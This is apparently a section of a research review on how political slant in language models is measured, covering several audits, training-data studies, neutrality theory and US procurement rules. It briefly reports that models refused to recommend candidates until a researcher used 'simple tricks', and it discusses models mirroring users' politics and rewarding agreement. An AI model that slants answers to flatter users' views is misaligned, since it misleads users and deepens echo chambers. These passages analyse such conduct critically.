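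Such a test needs more people per question than OvertonBench had. If a third of its participants were Republicans, about 20 Republicans would have answered each question, or roughly two for each of the 9.6 viewpoints on a typical political question. Recruiting 60 people from each of the four party groups in the climate survey would give 240 per question. If each person answered three questions, the test would need 4,800 participants to cover all 60 questions, or 1,200 to cover only the 15 political ones, which is almost exactly the number that Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited.

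## Do models treat opposing political sides alike?

A reply can cover several viewpoints and still favour one, for example by giving it better arguments or the last word. An answer's slant is the degree to which it favours one political side. Researchers look for slant with questionnaires, matching requests from opposite sides, readers' ratings, and forced choices between parties or candidates. The results often conflict. In 2025 and 2026, different tests found versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to be even-handed, left-leaning and overwhelmingly Republican. Much of this conflict arises because the tests measure different things.

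### Questionnaires and their wording

The Political Compass, the 62-statement questionnaire that Feng and colleagues used on their partisan models, is still a common test. It is inexpensive to run and places every model on the same two scales, but the scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gave the questionnaire 2,693 times to four small open models and further-trained versions of them. Rewording the instructions significantly changed the economic and social scores of all four models. Changing the settings that control how varied a model's output is had almost no effect. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, in which models' answers flipped when the models had to pick one of the questionnaire's options, and changed again when the models could answer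 freely.

Further training also moved the scores, whether the text was political or neutral. Kamal and colleagues trained each model on four political datasets and four neutral ones. Llama 3's social score shifted significantly after training on all four neutral datasets and three of the four political ones. A model's score can therefore move after training on partisan text for reasons unrelated to the text's politics. This weakens the evidence from Feng and colleagues but doesn't eliminate it, since the shifts they found generally matched the text's leaning. A comparison with neutral text would show how much of each shift to attribute to politics.

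A questionnaire also can't measure the political leaning of a model that doesn't choose an answer. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, which compares models with American voters, leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models because they refused too often, gave unstable answers or were sensitive to the order of the options. Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most balanced model in a newspaper's 2026 test. Excluding such models could make chatbots in general look more opinionated than they are.

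*POW* (2025) keeps the Political Compass's subject matter but gives models tasks, such as writing an essay, and records which positions they will argue for. Models rarely argued for extreme authoritarian positions or for those that combine free markets with social liberalism. This method measures the range of a model's positions. An average score hides that range, because a model that writes only moderate essays could have the same average as one that writes for both extremes.

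### Matching requests from opposite sides

Testers can also make the same request twice, once from each side, and compare the replies. A tester might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of charging fossil fuel companies for climate damage, then for one against it. If the first essay has three detailed arguments and the second has a few bullet points, the model has treated the two sides differently. This test works even for models that never state an opinion of their own.

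Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a large automated version, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests were for essays, stories, jokes, analyses of evidence and other text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
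| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The test mainly measures whether a model argues equally well for both sides, so a model can score high without balancing each reply. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments in 46% of its replies, more than any other model, so most of its replies presented only one side. That is reasonable when a user has asked for a persuasive essay.

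Anthropic had other models repeat the grading. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Because most pairs passed, much of this agreement could occur by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix* explains why. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. It also passed pairs in which both replies were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude gave such pairs failing grades. Claude's grading fits the stated criteria better, since a user who asks for an argument and gets a remark about complexity has received less help than a user on the other side. Still, Llama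 4's low score depends partly on the choice of grader.

The comparison between companies has another weakness. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, though Gemini still came first. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results, so the five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may not reflect the models themselves.

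The test also used another copy of Claude as the grader, with no human judgments to check its grades against. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, and only people on that side can say whether it does.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's results, describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotional liberal to emotional conservative. On immigration, the emotional liberal question asks about "racist border militarization", and the emotional conservative one includes a complaint that the country is being invaded.

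GPT-5 scores each reply between 0 and 1, where 0 is best, after looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

Unlike Anthropic's method, OpenAI's can detect bias in a reply to a neutral question. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Replies to neutral or mildly slanted questions were close to OpenAI's standard. Emotional questions produced more bias, and the effect was larger for liberal questions than for conservative ones. The two sets of questions aren't mirror images, however, so some of that difference may come from how OpenAI worded them.

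OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all replies, including those about recipes and computer code. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, nearly 1% of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still hold. A rate for political replies alone would be more useful.

Both companies wrote their own questions, chose their own standards and used their own models as the main graders. Neither company's published test includes models from 2026. The 2026 results below come from journalists and outside researchers.

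### Ratings by readers from both parties

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the replies. On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

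The Democrats' ratings make it harder to attribute the result to Republicans' suspicion of technology companies. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. They saw the second strongest in models from Elon Musk's xAI, although the company advertises them as unbiased. On average, readers' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models did not differ significantly from neutral.

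The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, and readers found the resulting replies less biased and of higher quality. On the death penalty, for example, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Some of the slant in ordinary replies is therefore easy to remove.

Ratings measure how fair a reply seems to readers, which may differ from how fair it is. Harrison reports Hall's warning that an answer can be factually correct without seeming neutral, or the reverse. The questions were mostly about values, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

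A reply can also avoid slant by saying very little. "Charging fossil fuel companies is a complex question on which people differ" favours nobody, but supporters and opponents would both find little in it to approve of. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) therefore groups readers by their position on the issue and looks for replies that people on opposing sides approve of, so a reply counts as neutral only if it gives both sides something of value.

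Many researchers replace human readers with model judges. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) used three such judges to score models in 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work, from −100 (right) to +100 (left). They also tested how the judges handle a balanced text by having them score three control replies. The left-leaning reply averaged 50, the right-leaning one −62 and the balanced one 15.5.

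The judges therefore placed a balanced reply slightly to the left. Seven of the eight models in the experiment averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, too close to zero to count as a clear lean. Claude's score would fall from 25 to about 9 if measured from the balanced reply instead of from zero. A single balanced reply isn't enough to justify that correction, but a score of zero from a model judge can't be assumed to be neutral.

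### Forced choices between candidates

In a forced-choice test, researchers tell the model to pick a side without hedging. On 21 October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races. The models had to name one candidate and could search the web. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican 92% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

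These percentages leave out refusals. 林承志 (2026) gives the underlying counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Convovo asked about each race three times, which produced 1,437 answers per model.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Anything else | 13 | 24 |

GPT-6.1 Sol named a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok 4.7 named a Republican in 66% of its answers. Their choices depended little on how each district votes. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

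A forced choice shows the direction and consistency of a preference, but not its strength. A model with a slight preference for the Democrat in every race would name the Democrat every time, just like a model with a strong preference. The 97% figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary political answers are extremely slanted.

Convovo then turned off web search for a sample of 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT-6.1 Sol chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok 4.7 declined 27 times and chose a Democrat in the other three races. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell University professor who leads Convovo, concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. GPT's came largely from Wikipedia, Reddit,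 the Associated Press and Axios.

The evidence is good for GPT, because its preference persisted without any search results, but weaker for Grok. A refusal shows no preference either way, and three answers are too few to establish one. In a later run of all 479 races without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT did so in 43. As 林承志 points out, the prompts without search also listed the candidates and their parties, so they changed two things at once. Models also write their own search queries, so Grok's searches about immigration and crime could themselves reflect a political lean. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of extra text that the researchers could neither read nor remove.

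Ordinary users are unlikely to see these recommendations, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested its developer interface with a prompt that required a recommendation, which is a fair reason not to treat the result as a description of ChatGPT. But Parikh later got similar recommendations from the apps with simple tricks, so the refusals didn't remove the underlying preference. That preference could still affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

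### Votes on parliamentary motions

Convovo's result covers one election and two models. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote for or against 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. Models could also abstain on the Spanish motions. The researchers removed each motion's introduction, which often contains persuasive language, so that models voted on the proposal itself.

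In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. This evidence is about an earlier generation of models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and small open models. A model that tends to vote "for" could also agree more with whichever parties support the most motions, so the scores should be compared with those of a program that votes for every motion.

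The researchers also placed the models on a map of party positions, where the Dutch results are less clearly progressive. On economics, the models were near the centre-left parties. On social questions, they scored about 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. The map estimates positions from voting patterns, so a model whose votes resembled no party's would probably end up near the middle. A small model's central position may therefore reflect inconsistent votes rather than moderate views.

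The most informative test kept each motion the same and changed only the party that had supposedly proposed it. If R(x, i) is 1 when a model supports motion i from party x and 0 when it opposes it, and R(–, i) is its vote when the prompt names no party, the effect of the party's name is

bias(x) = 100 × (1/n) × Σ [ R(x, i) − R(–, i) ]

where n is the number of motions. Suppose a model supports 60 of 100 motions with no party named and 50 when a conservative party is named. The party's score is −10. Chen and colleagues found the clearest negative scores for conservative and far-right parties, and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in all three countries. Because the proposals were identical, their content can't explain the difference. This is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the agreement scores, which could arise from a model's opinions about the policies.

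### Why recent audits disagree

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and classified the arguments in their answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative.

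All six percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions. If the test was that size, Claude and Grok differed by only one answer, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini differed by 22. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory, which shows that giving both sides isn't always desirable.

A much larger audit found GPT to be the most neutral of six models. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) studied the Swedish election of September 2026. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each response as supporting the proposal, opposing it or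 balanced.

On 77 of the 107 proposals, at least half of GPT's replies to the neutral prompts were balanced. The same was true of Grok 4.3 on only nine proposals. On 50 others, at least half of Grok's replies gave only arguments in favour. The table compares the results for OpenAI's models and Grok across four tests.

| Test | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Matching requests, 2025 | GPT-5: 89% even-handed | Grok 4: 96% even-handed |
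| Political questions, June 2026 | GPT-5.5: 80% only left-leaning | Grok 4.3: 40% only left-leaning |
| Swedish writing tasks, summer 2026 | GPT Chat Latest: mostly balanced on 77 of 107 proposals | Grok 4.3: mostly one-sided on 50 of 107 |
| Naming a candidate, October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 97% Democrats | Grok 4.7: 92% Republicans |

Some of the differences arise because the researchers asked models for different things. Anthropic's test compares the help a model gives two users on opposing sides, while the Post's test examines what a model says when the prompt names no side. A model can argue equally well for either side on request and still favour the left by default. In the Swedish study, the texts usually took the side the prompt suggested. When the prompt called a proposal a bad idea, 97% to 99% of the texts opposed it, and when the prompt called it a good idea, 83% to 93% supported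 it.

The Post and the Swedish study also tested different model versions in different languages. GPT may give one-sided answers to direct questions in English and balanced ones to writing tasks in Swedish, or the chat version in the Swedish study may be more cautious than the GPT-5.5 that the Post tested. Settling this would require running the same prompts on the same version.

Grok 4.3 appears in both 2026 audits, and its results partly agree. In the Post's test, it gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights, although left-leaning answers were more common overall. In the Swedish audit, it was more conservative than the other models on gender, migration and crime. Its average score on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants was 1.2 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), while the other five models averaged about zero. A single left–right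 score would hide these differences between issues.

### What the Swedish party comparison can show

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models' average positions on 97 proposals with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats. However, after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another, and they conclude that no model clearly prefers a party.

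Another weakness of the distances is that the Social Democrats might come out closest because their positions are milder than other parties', not because the models agree with them. Each party's position on a proposal is scored −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scored zero on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the distances in the study, from 1.45 to 1.92, fall within that range. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised a similar objection to survey scores, which make noncommittal models resemble the most divided groups. The study should report how far a model with no positions would be from each party.

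The neutral prompts may also have been biased towards the proposal, whatever it was. In the paper's example, the neutral version asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so it already asks for arguments in favour. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. The models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These proposals are politically opposed, so the models were probably largely following the prompt. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92 respectively. Both scores are conservative, which makes them better evidence of a political lean.

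The researchers have set aside 540 texts for people to check Gemini's classifications, but the checking is not yet finished. IssueBench, an earlier study that used the same method, found that all the models tested were closer to US Democrats than to Republicans. The Swedish result doesn't contradict this, because Sweden has more parties and its political centre is further left on taxes and welfare than that of the US.

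### Political content in the training data

A left-leaning default could come from the text a model learns to predict, from post-training, or from both. Most companies keep their training data secret. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied models whose data are public, including OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. They randomly sampled documents from six training datasets and had two language models classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

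| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main text collection | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, later filtered collection | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, text collection | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, text collection | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, example instructions and replies | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preferred and rejected replies | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

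Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contained less political content, but that content was more one-sided. Classification errors probably don't explain the imbalance. In a test on human-labelled news articles, the classifier missed more of the left-leaning articles than of the right-leaning ones, and a separate count based on the leanings of news outlets showed an imbalance in the same direction.

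Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the environment, with the models' own answers. The correlation averaged 0.88. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't show that the data caused the answers. The text collections are also so similar to one another (their average correlation is 0.96) that almost any model's answers would match almost any collection. To show that OLMo's lean comes from its data, researchers would need to retrain the model on different data. Feng and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, and their results suggest that data can have this effect.

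The OLMo results also suggest that the lean begins before post-training, since the base model already had the same positions as the later assistant versions, only more weakly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found centrist base models and left-leaning assistants, which seems to point to post-training instead. Both findings could be right if pretraining creates a faint lean and post-training strengthens it or makes it easier to measure. Base models often don't follow instructions, so their answers are noisy, and noise pushes an average towards the centre.

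### Reward models trained for truthfulness

Reward models, which score replies during post-training, can add their own political bias. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tests them with TwinViews, a collection of left- and right-leaning statements. All the ready-made reward models it tested gave the left-leaning statements higher scores. Developers had trained these models on human preferences, so the scores may reflect left-leaning views among the people who supplied those preferences.

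To rule out this explanation, the researchers trained new reward models only to distinguish true statements from false ones, using four datasets from which they excluded the political content they found. The new models still usually preferred the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually had a stronger preference. A much simpler program that learned only from short sequences of words did not clearly show this pattern, so the wording of true and false statements doesn't seem to explain it.

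The experiment can't establish that left-leaning statements are more often true, because many political statements express values and are neither true nor false. Khetan and Khetan quote one of the left-leaning statements, that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as any other citizen. Many conservatives would agree with it, so a reward model might score it higher because it is widely accepted.

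The lean may also have come from the starting models. The researchers built the truthfulness models from Pythia, and Ceron and colleagues counted 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Pythia's training text. Training for truthfulness may have left an existing lean in place or brought it out. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a model trained only on facts will be politically neutral.

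### Coverage and perceived slant

Among seven models compared by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted. They used coverage scores from OvertonBench and slant ratings collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and found a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. This suggests that developers may not be able to improve both at once.

OvertonBench's cut-off, an average rating of 4 out of 5 from a viewpoint's holders, could produce such a result. Suppose five groups of equal size read two replies. A committed reply gets 4.5 from two groups and 2 from the other three, so its coverage is 0.4 and many readers see it as slanted. A cautious reply gets 3.5 from every group. It seems neutral and has a higher average rating (3.5 against 3.0), but its coverage is zero because no group's rating reaches 4.

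*Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on how to organise evaluations, cites the correlation as proof that covering several viewpoints isn't the same as giving safe, centrist answers. That conclusion is right, but it follows from the definitions alone. For example, a reply that says only that people disagree has no slant, but it doesn't represent anyone's view.

The correlation is weak evidence of a trade-off. With seven models, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. The slant ratings and the coverage scores also came from different people reading different sets of replies. A single reply could do well on both measures, since a text that states each group's case in terms the group accepts could earn a 4 from all five groups without favouring any of them. Asking the same participants to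 rate the same replies for slant and for how well each reply represents the participant's own view would show how often replies do well on both.

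## Who decides which viewpoints count, and should answers depend on the user?

Any test of coverage or slant requires someone to decide which viewpoints belong in an answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or large parts of the population would agree with it. This rule works well for many political questions but poorly for popular errors, rare opinions and disputes between countries. Developers must also decide how much space to give each viewpoint and whether answers should change with the user's politics.

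### A popular factual error

Suppose 30% of voters believe that volcanoes release more carbon dioxide each year than people do. Human emissions are far larger, and no good evidence supports the belief. But the definition requires only evidence *or* public support, and 30% is a large part of the population. Read literally, the definition counts this false belief as a reasonable answer.

Sorensen and colleagues introduce the Overton window for questions with no single established correct answer, so they would probably exclude this one. But under their definition, overwhelming agreement can make an answer correct without proof, so an error that nearly everybody believed would count as correct. The simplest fix is to consult the evidence first, and public opinion only if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

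Some political viewpoints rest on a factual error. A voter might oppose charging fossil fuel companies for climate damage because of the mistaken belief about volcanoes. Opposing the charge is still a position on policy, and other people hold it for other reasons. A good reply would include this position, explain why some people hold it, and correct the claim about volcanoes.

### A rare but well-argued opinion

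Now suppose 2% of voters think the companies' past shareholders should pay for the damage. They argue that these shareholders kept the profits, while a charge on the companies today would fall on customers and employees who had no part in the decisions. The argument deserves consideration, but the view has too little support to count as popular. It also fits poorly under the other criterion, suggestive evidence, because the dispute is mainly about fairness. The definition therefore doesn't clearly cover a moral position with good arguments but few supporters.

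Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people for their answers, grouping similar ones, and then polling people on which answers are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. The result depends on how the second poll is worded. The 2% who agree with the shareholder proposal will fall below almost any threshold, but many people who disagree with it may still say it is defensible. Asking whether an answer is defensible is the better test, because votes for women and the abolition of slavery also began with few supporters.

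The first survey can still miss such a rare view, so researchers should add arguments from books, articles and public debates before running the second poll.

### A view one country accepts and another rejects

The definition refers to "the population" but doesn't specify which one. Most governments regard Crimea as part of Ukraine, while Russia claims it. A model that followed opinion in the user's country could give people in Kyiv and Moscow contradictory answers about which country Crimea belongs to.

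In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu argue that a factual question can have several legitimate answers, depending on which authorities a person recognises. They collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, and tested whether four language models acknowledged the disputes. None did so reliably, and reasoning mode hurt more than it helped.

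Their argument is strong for borders, where recognition by governments is part of what people disagree about. It is weaker for things people can measure, because a government that denies a famine doesn't change the number of deaths. In both cases, a model can avoid choosing one population's view by naming who holds each position. For example, it can tell users in both Kyiv and Moscow that most governments recognise Crimea as Ukrainian and that Russia claims it, and the statement is true in both places.

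For questions about values, the relevant population usually depends on the question. Someone in France who asks what people think about gun control in Texas needs the views of Texans. However, surveys are a poor guide to the range of opinion in countries that punish dissent, because people there may hide what they think.

### How much space each viewpoint gets

A developer with a list of viewpoints can divide an answer among them in several ways. Suppose 60% of voters want to charge the companies, 30% would tax future emissions instead, and 10% would do neither. The first group needs 60 words to feel fully represented, the second 90 and the third 150, because the less familiar positions take longer to explain. If a group gets fewer words than it needs, its satisfaction falls in proportion. The table shows the results for a 240-word reply, with the groups in the same order.

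| Rule | Words for each view | Satisfaction of each group | Average over all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to support | 144 / 72 / 24 | 100% / 80% / 16% | 86% |
| Equal space | 80 / 80 / 80 | 100% / 89% / 53% | 92% |
| Protect the worst-served group | 48 / 72 / 120 | 80% / 80% / 80% | 80% |

Dividing space by support shows readers which opinions are common. In this example, though, it gives the majority 84 more words than it needs and the smallest group only a sentence or two. It also requires opinion data, which Sorensen and colleagues point out may not exist for many open-ended questions.

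Equal space needs no poll, but it depends on how somebody counts the viewpoints. Suppose the developer splits "charge the companies" into two viewpoints, one held by people who think the companies caused the damage and the other by people who think they profited from it. There are now four viewpoints with 60 words each. The share of the reply in favour of the charge rises from 33% to 50%, and each rival's share falls from 33% to 25%, although no voter has changed their mind. In general, splitting one of n viewpoints into k parts raises its share from

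1/n to k / (n + k − 1)

so splitting it into five parts would give it 71% of the reply. If space depends on support, the parts still get 60% between them.

The MaxMin objective aims to protect the worst-served group. Under this rule, the split changes nothing if the same 48 words satisfy both halves. If each half needs 60 words of its own, the share in favour of the charge rises from 20% to 33%. The rule also gives more words to groups that are harder to satisfy. If opponents of both policies needed 600 words to feel fully represented, they would get 192 of the 240 words, and every group's satisfaction would fall to 32%.

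A sensible compromise for a general assistant is to give each viewpoint enough space for its main argument and, where a good poll exists, to state the percentage of people who support it. Readers can then learn how common an opinion is without getting a shortened argument for it.

### Can a model be politically neutral?

All of these rules help some viewpoints more than others. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no developer can avoid this. By political neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they give four main reasons why it is impossible in theory:

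- Neutrality itself promotes particular values, such as tolerance and civility.
- The middle of the political spectrum isn't neutral, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and other people's intentions are hidden.

There are also technical obstacles. People's biases enter a model through its training data and the feedback that shapes it. Because models choose their words partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

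Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways developers can approximate it.

| Approach | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | It can withhold information people need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | It can frustrate users, and the chosen facts may suggest a position |
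| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Answers get long and may create false balance |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and political sides consistently | It ignores users' individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
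| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Some of the models may spread misinformation |

One proposal for making systems more transparent is a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings and their likely sources, with separate labels for different countries.

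Developers have to choose among the approaches in the table, since a model can't both ignore a user's politics and mirror them. In early 2025, the researchers tested several models on political questions, having decided in advance which approach suited each type of question. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, as they wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same in 68.8% of its answers about universal human rights, where they wanted a direct answer. Whether that was a fault depends on whether those rights are open to reasonable disagreement. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and a small human check found only 75% agreement with its classifications.

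The best reply to the impossibility argument is neutrality of justification, which Fisher and colleagues discuss themselves. A principle is neutral in this sense if the case for it doesn't assume that one way of life is better than another, even if its effects help one side. For example, a developer could include every viewpoint that at least half of the public considers defensible, without considering which party would benefit. This answers the objections about moderates and silence, because a neutral justification doesn't require a neutral position or neutral effects. Fisher and colleagues accept that such neutrality may be possible for people who share the values behind it, such as tolerance.

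The reply succeeds, but it doesn't tell a developer which rule to choose. Equal space and proportional space both have impartial justifications, yet in the example equal space gave the smallest group 33% of the answer and proportional space gave it 10%. A developer could choose whichever rule helped its own side and then offer the impartial reason for it. Publishing the rule before testing its effects would make this harder.

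### Neutrality in US government contracts

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that makes ideological neutrality a condition for the language models the US government buys. The order doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

The Office of Management and Budget's guidance of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, quotes the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from "intentionally encod[ing] partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model may therefore argue for one side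 on request.

The order demands neutrality but takes a political side. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases and agendas it is meant to keep out. Americans disagree about such programmes along political lines. A government may choose what it buys, but that only justifies the order as a purchasing preference and doesn't make it a neutral standard.

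The guidance relies mostly on documents from sellers and sets no maximum level of bias. Agencies must put the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) described the requirement in its procurement guidance that May. Sellers must provide at least a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report violations. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of replies to matching political prompts. National security systems are exempt, although the budget office encourages agencies to apply the principles to them.

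The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, revised its version of the requirement. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply. The June draft dropped that qualification, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, and its coalition partners objected that the provision was technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse.

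*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

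That phrase leaves room for disagreement. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". If an official asks what a carbon tax would cost and the model adds the main political objections, one reader might consider the answer balanced, while another might consider the objections unsolicited.

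The order remains in force, so agencies must still buy only models that follow its principles. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director decides otherwise. The GSA clause had an effective date of 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

### The case for adapting to the user, and the risk

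An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can adapt its political answers to each user, which can show respect for the user's values. Someone who cares most about the cost of living will learn more from a comparison of candidates that covers prices than from a general one. If answers don't reflect what users care about, the developer's idea of what matters will shape every answer.

Generic answers can also serve some people badly. *Personalization in Practice*, a study of 1,200 people and 60 tasks by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, describes a double bind in which marginalised groups get either stereotypes or generic replies that may not be relevant to them. Using what a person has said about their priorities could avoid both problems.

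A model that adapts its answers to the user risks telling people what they already believe. Models already cover fewer opposing opinions when a user reveals a belief. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their views, so a company that trains for user satisfaction may reward agreement. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a paper about how ChatGPT responds to users' inferred politics, warns of echo chambers and notes that people may be unaware that a model is adapting to them. The Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths describe a feedback loop in which users of agreeable chatbots become more and more confident, the Columbia Journalism Review reports.

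An average can also hide personalised slant. Suppose 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents of the damages charge each get answers in which 80% of the arguments favour their own side. The arguments split evenly across all the answers, even though no user has read a balanced answer. Slant audits that use accounts with no history would miss this personalisation.

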